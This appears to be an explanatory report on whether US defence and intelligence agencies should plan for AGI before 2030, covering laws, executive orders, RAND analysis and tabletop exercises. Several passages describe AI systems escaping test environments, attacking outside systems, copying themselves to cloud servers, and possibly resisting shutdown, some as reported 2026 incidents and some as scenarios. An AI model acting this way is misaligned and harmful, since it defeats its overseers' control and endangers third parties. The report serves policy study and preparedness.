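# Should national-security agencies plan now for AGI possibly arriving before 2030?

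## What would planning for AGI mean, and what have US agencies been told to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Several of the leading AI companies are trying to build it, and some of their executives, along with some researchers and former officials, expect it before 2030. Such a system could matter a great deal for espionage, cyberwarfare and the balance of military power, so analysts, companies and legislators are debating whether defence and intelligence agencies should start preparing now. Supporters point out that large agencies take years to change. Opponents think the date is guesswork, or that preparing for AGI would divert effort from adopting the AI that already exists. The debate is mostly American, as are most of the companies and nearly all of the laws and orders at issue, and China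 appears chiefly as the rival.

There is no agreed test for AGI, and existing definitions differ more than they seem to. IBM's definition, which Jon Harper quoted in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, requires a system to match people on any task. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an early draft of the US defence act for fiscal 2026, which required only "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Someone could fairly argue that AI is already close to meeting the draft's definition, while a system that fell short of people on even one task would not meet IBM's. CongressBody passed the final act without a definition of AGI.

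Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" has also been the US government's official name for all AI, including software that predicts when a truck will need repair. From here on, "Super Intelligence", written as two capitalised words, always refers to the government's label.

### Four kinds of planning

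"Planning for AGI" could mean anything from having a few analysts read test results to running a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

The cheapest kind of planning is monitoring, which means tracking what AI systems can do and what rivals are building. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and codes, has had orders since June 2026 to run classified tests of how well new AI models can hack. Contingency plans and exercises are the next cheapest. In a tabletop exercise, for example, senior officials might play through the week after they learn that a Chinese laboratory has automated most of its own research. They can find the exercise useful without believing that this will happen by a given year.

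Standing preparations are practical changes made before any crisis. For example, Congress told the NSA's director in Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defence act to write guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These preparations cost more and take longer, but much of the work is useful even if AGI never arrives, since today's models are worth stealing too. The last kind is a national programme to build AGI first or to stop a rival from doing so. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed one modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a programme would be very expensive and hard to reverse, and it could provoke a race to build AGI.

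Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these meanings of planning. People who say "wait" often object to the national programme, while people who say "plan" may want little more than monitoring and a few exercises. These views are compatible, and on paper the US government has come close to holding both.

### The Biden administration: prepare for a range of outcomes

In October 2024 President Biden signed the first National Security Memorandum devoted to AI. It dealt mainly with "frontier" models, the most capable ones at any given time. Biden directed the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two such models before their release, and told the intelligence agencies to get better at spotting foreign threats to American AI developers. In the terms above, these orders amount to monitoring plus some standing preparation. Biden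 also used the memorandum to push agencies to adopt AI.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented it in a speech at the National Defense University. He said that experts disagreed about where AI was going, with some expecting explosive progress and others a plateau, and that policymakers had to be ready for the whole spectrum of possibilities in 2025, 2027, 2030 and after. This is hedged planning, which means preparing for several possible AI futures without betting on one date or outcome. He still took this approach after leaving office. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he and Tal Feldman sorted the possible futures by whether AI keeps advancing towards superintelligence or levels off, how easily others can copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing. They argued for a strategy that would hold up across the combinations.

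Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was blunter about the date. In March 2025, two months after leaving office, he told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that extraordinarily capable systems were likely within a couple of years, quite probably during Donald Trump's term, and that the label AGI would fit them even though he disliked it. Klein asked why, if officials believed this, they had not done more. Buchanan replied, roughly, that they had laid foundations, including the testing institute and the limits on chip exports to China. That answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but it shows a gap between what a senior official expected and what the government had ordered agencies to do, since nothing in the published instructions assumed AGI by 2028.

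### Trump's first year: speed, and doubts about imminent AGI

Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to the White House in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention AGI and deals mainly with innovation, data centres, exports and adoption. But it also includes instructions for two kinds of monitoring that someone planning for AGI would want. The government was to test frontier models for national-security risks, and the intelligence agencies were to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects.

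The following month, two of the White House's AI advisers commented directly on timelines. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many observers found a smaller advance than they had expected. David Sacks, who led on AI policy, wrote on X that the "doomer" story, in which one model would begin to improve itself and leave every competitor behind, had failed. He said the leading models were instead performing at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been effectively disproved.

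Sacks and Krishnan made different claims. Sacks's point bears on whether one company or country could get far ahead of the others. That matters a lot for the drastic proposals but little for whether AGI arrives by 2030, since several laboratories could reach it within months of each other. Krishnan's claim was about the date, and a single disappointing release is weak evidence for it. Neither adviser argued against monitoring frontier AI, which the Action Plan had just told agencies to do.

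### Section 1535: Congress orders a committee

The Pentagon's only legal duty to plan for AGI by name comes from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026. The act, Congress's annual defence policy bill, became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces in full, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026.

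The committee is very senior. Its co-chairs are the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and the second-ranking officer in the US military, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other seats go to the second-in-command of each service, four under secretaries, the Pentagon's chief AI officer and whoever else the Secretary chooses to add. Congress gave it six tasks:

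- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, up to and including AGI;
- analyse where AI and its supporting technologies are heading, from AI agents to new chip designs;
- assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- work out how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders in the field;
- draw up a strategy for adoption and oversight, with guardrails, ways for humans to override the systems, measurable goals and an estimate of the money and people required;
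- study the threat from adversaries who use advanced AI, and develop options for defending against it.

Most of this is monitoring and contingency planning. The estimate of resources could lead to standing preparations, but only if someone acts on it. Congress did not ask the committee to consider building AGI or find ways to prevent China from building it.

The procedural requirements are light by comparison. The committee must meet at least once every three months, and the Deputy Secretary must send Congress a report on its findings by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section expires on 31 December 2027, two years before 2030. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, calculate that the committee may meet only three or four times before the report is due. They also note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and they worry that its busy members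 will delegate the work to subordinates who aim to produce an acceptable document and postpone the hard disagreements. However, the Pentagon has used similar committees to make real progress on software and autonomous systems, and in March Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public material showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the deadline or that the committee had met, and no later announcement has been found. The lack of public information is weak evidence either way, because the law does not require the department to tell anyone. If the committee started on time, it should be most of the way through its report by now.

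Congress is not obviously adding to the mandate either. Basumallik and colleagues' survey of the House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 act lists provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement, adversaries' AI, the reporting of AI incidents inside the department and the use of AI agents at scale, but none on AGI. The listed provisions concern AI that the military is already buying or facing, though the drafts may change before a final text.

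In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department that emphasized speed. In it, according to Kraus, he asked officials to treat trade-offs "as if we were at war" and to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove obstacles to adoption. A committee charged with thinking carefully about systems that do not exist yet also has to compete with this push for the same people's time.

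### The June 2026 orders: a new mission, little new authority

The White House acted in 2026 in response to a specific model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. It was so good at finding software flaws that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but cancelled the event, telling reporters that the text might get in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

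In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the NSA and several other agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, and made the NSA's director responsible for deciding when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Press accounts usually shorten this to 30 days before public release, but a participating developer that gives selected banks and software firms early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, would give the government access before those firms.

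All of it is voluntary. The order explicitly bars reading it as a licence or permit scheme, so the government can invite cooperation but not compel it. The order also provides no new money. Trump made implementation subject to existing appropriations and asked the budget office to check whether current grant programmes had funds to redirect. The NSA does now have a standing job, which it did not have in this form before, of testing frontier models and setting a threshold for their hacking ability. This is the clearest US example of monitoring, but it covers only hacking. A model that could plan a military campaign better than any general staff would fall below the threshold if it hacked no better than its predecessors.

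Reactions split less along party lines than one might expect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought it a step in the right direction, but worried that giving the NSA's director so much discretion would let the government punish companies it was in dispute with, most obviously Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, supported the policy but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled" a year earlier.

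On 5 June Trump followed with a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. It gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement rules so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly and from more than one supplier. It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the department's policy on autonomous weapons, with annual reviews after that. The procurement order is about adoption, but both camps have reason to want it, because an agency that can take on a new model in weeks is better prepared for a sudden jump in capability than one that needs two years.

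### September to November 2026: new names

On 29 September Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. The White House announced it in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI, and that old rules, contracts and grants keep their wording. The only substantive step still to come is a proper definition for Congress, which Trump gave the science adviser Michael Kratsios 60 days to draft.

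The order is therefore not evidence either way about whether the administration expects superintelligence. It also makes the record harder to interpret, because an agency's "Super Intelligence strategy" may be a strategy for chatbots.

The same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike the change of vocabulary, the accord sets out practical measures, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as four layers of control over frontier models. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each already disclosed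 that models had reached beyond their test environments, and the companies promised to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump described it as morally binding. It gives duties to the companies but none to defence and intelligence agencies.

Also in September, after a summit with China, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (2026). The channel is a classic contingency measure that lets the two governments talk when something has gone wrong and neither is sure who did it. The "super intelligence" in the headline is again the government's term for AI in general, which is the subject of the dialogue.

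On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The Force is to coordinate federal work on AI, consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations, and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day that Trump had not specified what powers it would have. For now its influence comes from the posts its members already hold. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, oversees the Pentagon's AI office and has a seat by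 law on the Section 1535 committee. Those posts could make the Force a useful place to decide who prepares for what, but Trump's announcement did not give it that job.

In November, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new web address. The department said programmes, tenders and partnerships would continue as before, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). A more important change in August 2025 drew less notice. The office's chief had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but since then the office has been one level lower, under the research chief, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's spending watchdog.

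### Who is there to do the work?

That GAO report, of 14 October 2026, is the best public evidence on whether the Pentagon has enough people to carry out instructions like these. The auditors examined "Responsible AI", the AI office's programme for making the department's systems safe and trustworthy. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for this work as of February. The department counted 378 separate uses of AI at the time.

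The programme also has a coordinating council, and its record is a reason to be cautious about relying on the Steering Committee. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the GAO report, officials told GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because other work took priority. Officials from four parts of the department said meetings would have helped with problems they had during those months. The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter defining its members' roles. GAO recommended that the office define those roles and how often the council meets, and that it address the staffing gap. The department agreed to both recommendations.

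None of this concerns AGI directly, and the staffing figure was eight months old when GAO published it. Sceptics can question why a department that cannot staff the oversight of its existing AI should plan for AI that nobody has built, while supporters of planning can argue that it should start early because posts stay empty for years. The law requires the Steering Committee to hold a minimum number of meetings and report on its work by a set date, requirements the council did not have.

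## Why do RAND and others say agencies should hedge now?

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a short paper on AGI for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation with long ties to the US military. Mitre made the argument to a Senate subcommittee the next month. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) conceded that the pace of progress is uncertain and hotly disputed, but argued that AGI is plausible and its consequences so profound that the agencies should plan for it. He asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent in the field.

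In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd give no date for human-level AI but treat it as a "technically credible possibility". They argue that assuming otherwise could leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt" when it arrived. Like Sullivan, they favour hedged planning over a strategy fitted to one scenario. A plan that assumes an American company builds it first in 2027 would be little help if three companies in two countries built it in 2031.

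Someone who gives AGI only a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2030 can still accept that it is "plausible". The case for hedging therefore depends mostly on AGI's possible consequences, which Mitre and Predd sorted into five problems.

### The five problems

The most dramatic is the wonder weapon, RAND's term for a sudden AI-enabled capability that gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that one cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind.

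On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date". The two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

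A change that fast supports the "sudden" part of Mitre's worry much more than the "decisive" part. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company network is also very different from a rival's military command system. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, though with safeguards, so no state has it to itself. At $168 a break-in, cheap hacking by many people looks like a more immediate danger than one country's monopoly.

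AGI could also shift the balance of power more slowly. Mitre cites Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), for the view that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. Armed forces that used AGI at scale might be able to find submarines and other things that now survive by hiding, or might get more from masses of cheap drones than from a few precise weapons. On this problem, people who want to hedge partly agree with those who would rather concentrate on adoption. Militaries already use AI in combat, but there is no evidence yet that it has altered the balance between the major powers.

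Mitre warns that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" to nonexperts, explaining each step in making a dangerous weapon and adjusting its advice when something goes wrong. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but argues that progress in related fields is making the practical work easier and that AI agents may do some of it themselves. Here too the evidence is mostly expert worry, since no public case shows an amateur building such a weapon with AI's help.

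Artificial entities are AI systems autonomous enough to count as independent actors. Mitre described an AGI that could "break out of the box", operate across the internet and, in the extreme case, resist being turned off because that would stop it from reaching its objective. In March 2025 this was the most speculative of the five. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had left their test environment and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists this incident among several that came to light within about three weeks, with others at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Chinese company Moonshot.

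So AI systems far short of Mitre's AGI have already escaped containment. It is much less clear whether they were pursuing aims of their own. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a "confused" model chasing a benchmark score, and they ask what the test instructions said, since a badly worded task can produce the same behaviour. The public accounts do not establish that any system fought its operators to stay switched on. But for an agency that has to contain a runaway model, it will matter little at first whether the model is confused or hostile.

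The last problem, instability, could arise before AGI does. Leaders who believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may strike first or build up arms, even if they are wrong. Mitre compares this to the miscalculations people feared in the Cold War. Companies and countries are clearly racing each other on AI, but no government is known to have come close to using force over it.

In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse. If Washington rushed to build a wonder weapon before China could, it would alarm Beijing and leave itself less time to check that the system does what its makers intend. If the government restricted access to the strongest models to keep them from amateurs, the armed forces and their suppliers might adopt AI more slowly. An agency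 that plans only for the threat it fears most can easily make other problems worse.

### What RAND's exercises found missing

RAND has tried to find out what a government would need by simulating crises. In a "Day After AGI" exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players are briefed on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, debate what to recommend, and then learn how the situation has changed, usually for the worse. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. Three published reports cover 20 of them.

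*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in game time, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

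The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to get forces ready around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, before the AI spread further. A government can hardly do both at once, and choosing wrongly would be disastrous. Players therefore wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI-enabled attack and trace its source fast. They doubted that it had the people for this, because most of the talent works in private companies. They also wanted backup communications, sturdier infrastructure, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. Nobody was sure which systems the government could switch off, or whether it could do so without the owners' cooperation.

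Some measures, such as hardening the networks behind critical infrastructure and military command, made sense whoever was to blame in the scenario. Most would also be worth taking if AGI never came, since human hackers attack the same networks.

In Two Moonshots, a game about a race to AGI, players hear that the Chinese leadership has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then hear that an American company which says it has reached AGI wants direct government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in six runs, players first needed to know whether the technical claims were true, and had no quick way to find out. They also wanted to know whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would were more willing to accept steps that sped up American AI, even if these made the relationship with China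 more dangerous. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players had no agreed definition of AGI, and how they defined it affected how much time they thought they had.

The third report, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), has the largest sample, with 119 participants across ten exercises on a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. RAND has also run exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

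These exercises cannot show how likely any of the crises is. The designers decide that the rogue agents exist, so players naturally ask for better tools against them. The Robot Insurgency groups were also less official than the format suggests, since only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or similar organisations. RAND funds the work partly through gifts from donors who have long worried about AI risk, among them Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, though it says donors have no influence on its findings. The exercises are better evidence of gaps in preparation. If experienced people cannot say who has the authority to shut down a data centre, someone should probably find out, which would take little time or money.

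### Planning around responses instead of forecasts

Matan Chorev and Predd argued from history in their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay "America Should Assume the Worst About AI". They wrote that presidents rarely choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an administration's plans, although officials could see many of the underlying forces beforehand. Chorev and Predd wanted leaders to think through, while there was still time, the hardest problems AI might force them to deal with. But their examples are all crises that happened. Governments also prepare for many that never come, and a fair count would include those.

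Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) address the problem of picking scenarios more systematically in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top, but they argue that this fails when nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Even a correct ranking can mislead. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms.

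They propose starting from what a government would have to be able to do. Take a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. Officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal power it would need to stop the machines, all without a view on whether this will happen in 2027 or ever. The full method has three steps:

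- Build a library of scenarios that differ as much as possible. The pilot used four classes of threat (concentration of power, loss of control, biological weapons and cyberattacks) and varied the scenarios within each class along three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether the harm was intended.
- Rate each government capability against each scenario. Raters ask whether it applies, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation and whether anything could replace it, then score how well it works and how much harm it does to others.
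- Choose a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule, for instance, favours capabilities that help in many scenarios and seldom backfire.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every ranking rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed AI system. Existing agencies also appeared better prepared for biological and cyber crises than for loss of control over AI.

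These results are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues say. They rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They also acknowledge that their scenarios suit a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. The method is promising because an agency can use it to decide what to work on without first settling when AGI will arrive. It doesn't help the agency decide how much to spend, because it counts every scenario in the library equally, regardless of how likely it is.

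Others give similar advice. In another RAND study, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should try to avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AGI takes. They treat this as separate from any plan to win the AGI race or slow it down. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) held a meeting on "no regrets" preparation with two Democratic congressmen, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Participants broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems become more capable and autonomous, so preparation need not wait for a single AGI milestone. In Canada, the workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* called on governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

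### The hedging argument as arithmetic

How much should an agency spend on something that may not happen? The logic of hedging fits into one inequality. Prepare if

**p × L × s > C**

where *p* is the probability of the crisis, *L* is the loss it would cause, *s* is the share of that loss that preparation would avoid, and *C* is the cost of preparing.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AGI-related crisis before 2030, that the crisis would cost the country $500 billion, and that a programme of exercises, plans and extra analysts would prevent 2 per cent of the damage. The expected benefit is 0.10 × $500 billion × 0.02, or $1 billion. If the programme costs $300 million, the agency should fund it, as it should whenever the chance of a crisis is above 3 per cent.

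But suppose the people who run the programme would otherwise have put existing AI to work on maintenance and logistics, and that this work would have been worth $900 million. The true cost is then $1.2 billion, the probability has to exceed 12 per cent, and the same programme fails the test even though nobody has changed their mind about AGI. The result depends on whether *C* includes the value of the displaced work, which is why sceptics who stress adoption can accept much of RAND's reasoning and still reject a particular plan.

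The share avoided, *s*, is probably the hardest number to estimate. It should count only what starting now adds over starting later, which depends on lead time, or how long an agency needs to prepare. An agency that needs four years has to start before the evidence is clear, while one that needs three months might as well wait. Unfilled posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme suggest that some offices are closer to four years than to three months.

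No-regrets measures are easier to justify because their everyday benefits offset part or all of *C*. A better-defended network can pay for itself even if *p* is zero. The inequality is least useful when someone assumes an enormous *L*, because almost any expense then looks justified, including measures that might provoke a rival and so raise *p*.

### Who else has asked for preparation?

Anthropic gave an unusually specific forecast in its March 2025 submission to the White House on the coming AI Action Plan. It said it expected powerful AI, meaning systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for federal testing of models for national-security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, classified channels for AI laboratories and intelligence agencies to share warnings, and faster government adoption of AI.

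Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave Congress the same timetable in June 2025, when he told the House committee on competition with China that he expected transformative technology by the end of 2026. Mark Beall, who used to work on AI strategy at the Pentagon, testified at the same hearing. His talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* recommends export controls and deterrence ("protect"), military adoption ("promote"), and more openness between industry and government, along with diplomacy with China ("prepare"). He would also nationalise AI companies if necessary, which goes well beyond what a hedging argument alone supports.

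By November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for more. His "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These duties would fall mainly on companies, but the government would need people who can judge whether a training run is risky. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic has a commercial interest in being taken seriously and in selling AI to the government, which makes its forecasts somewhat less trustworthy. But a company trying only to make money would be unlikely to propose letting the government block its training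 runs.

Officials are worried too, at least those who answered a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of them had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service, and that nearly half had a Defense Department background. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10 per cent or more, and the median estimate was 33 per cent.

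The sample is small and does not represent the national-security workforce. More than 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who choose such work may worry more than their colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, supported the survey. The middle half of the answers ranged so widely, from 15 to 75 per cent, that respondents may have had quite different events in mind. On the other hand, the survey closed six days before OpenAI's disclosure. Tkeshelashvili said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the July and August incidents would surely have influenced the results.

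The respondents were less confident than Anthropic that AGI would arrive soon. About 63 per cent expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80 per cent by 2035, which is only modest support for a date before 2030. They agreed more about the state of the institutions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents saw no mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control, even if someone spotted one.

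## Should planning extend to a government AGI project or to sabotaging rivals?

If an agency runs an exercise for a crisis that never comes, it loses a few afternoons of staff time. A mistaken decision to start a national AGI project, or to sabotage China's, would be much harder to recover from. These proposals depend on fairly specific predictions about the next few years, so they need better evidence than hedging does.

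### From trendlines to "The Project"

The best-known of these stories is a June 2024 essay series by a former OpenAI employee who now runs a hedge fund. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. He extrapolated three trends, measuring growth in orders of magnitude (one order is a factor of ten):

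- Compute, the computing power that goes into training a model, was growing by about half an order a year, or roughly threefold.
- Algorithmic efficiency was adding about another half an order a year, because better methods got the same results from less compute.
- "Unhobbling" meant making better use of a model, for instance by giving it tools and letting it work as an agent. Aschenbrenner expected these gains to come in jumps and put no yearly rate on them.

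Multiplying the first two gives "effective compute". Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI went from GPT-2, which Aschenbrenner compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027 and to bring a second jump in ability of the same size, to the level of people with PhDs.

The two headline rates, each half an order of magnitude a year, together give a 10,000-fold increase in four years, so a 100,000-fold increase would take five years rather than four. That one-year delay would hardly matter. The inference from effective compute to ability is weaker, because nobody knows how many orders of magnitude separate GPT-4 from an AI that can do research. The comparison with school grades, which Aschenbrenner himself called flawed, cannot settle this. Soon afterwards, Kannegieter (2024) objected in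 *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI, because hundreds of millions of AI researchers working in parallel might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he argued that the US government would never leave such a technology to start-ups and would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this required nationalisation. The leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture and work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site.

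One of Aschenbrenner's reasons was that he thought no private company could keep out spies. He also thought that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, and that commercial rivals would rush through the most dangerous stage of development, whereas a single project with a clear lead could pause for a few months if its tests looked worrying. He described The Project as a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also called it the only "sane" option, so he was plainly recommending it too.

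Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker*, who wrote in November that several had already come true: spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spies target AI companies, traditional software firms are struggling, and AI outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner has since made a bolder forecast, telling investors on 24 November that 2027 could bring about three years of AI progress in one. He has a financial stake in this forecast, and his fund lost 65 per cent in the third quarter, so being right about the technology has not made him reliable about all its consequences.

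The Project itself has not appeared, and the leading companies are still competitors. Aschenbrenner's prediction runs to 2028, so it could still come true. But he expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI that could hack critical systems, to push Washington into a project. Claude Mythos was a demonstration of roughly that kind, and Trump responded with voluntary testing rather than a government project.

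### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to what most people mean by AGI.

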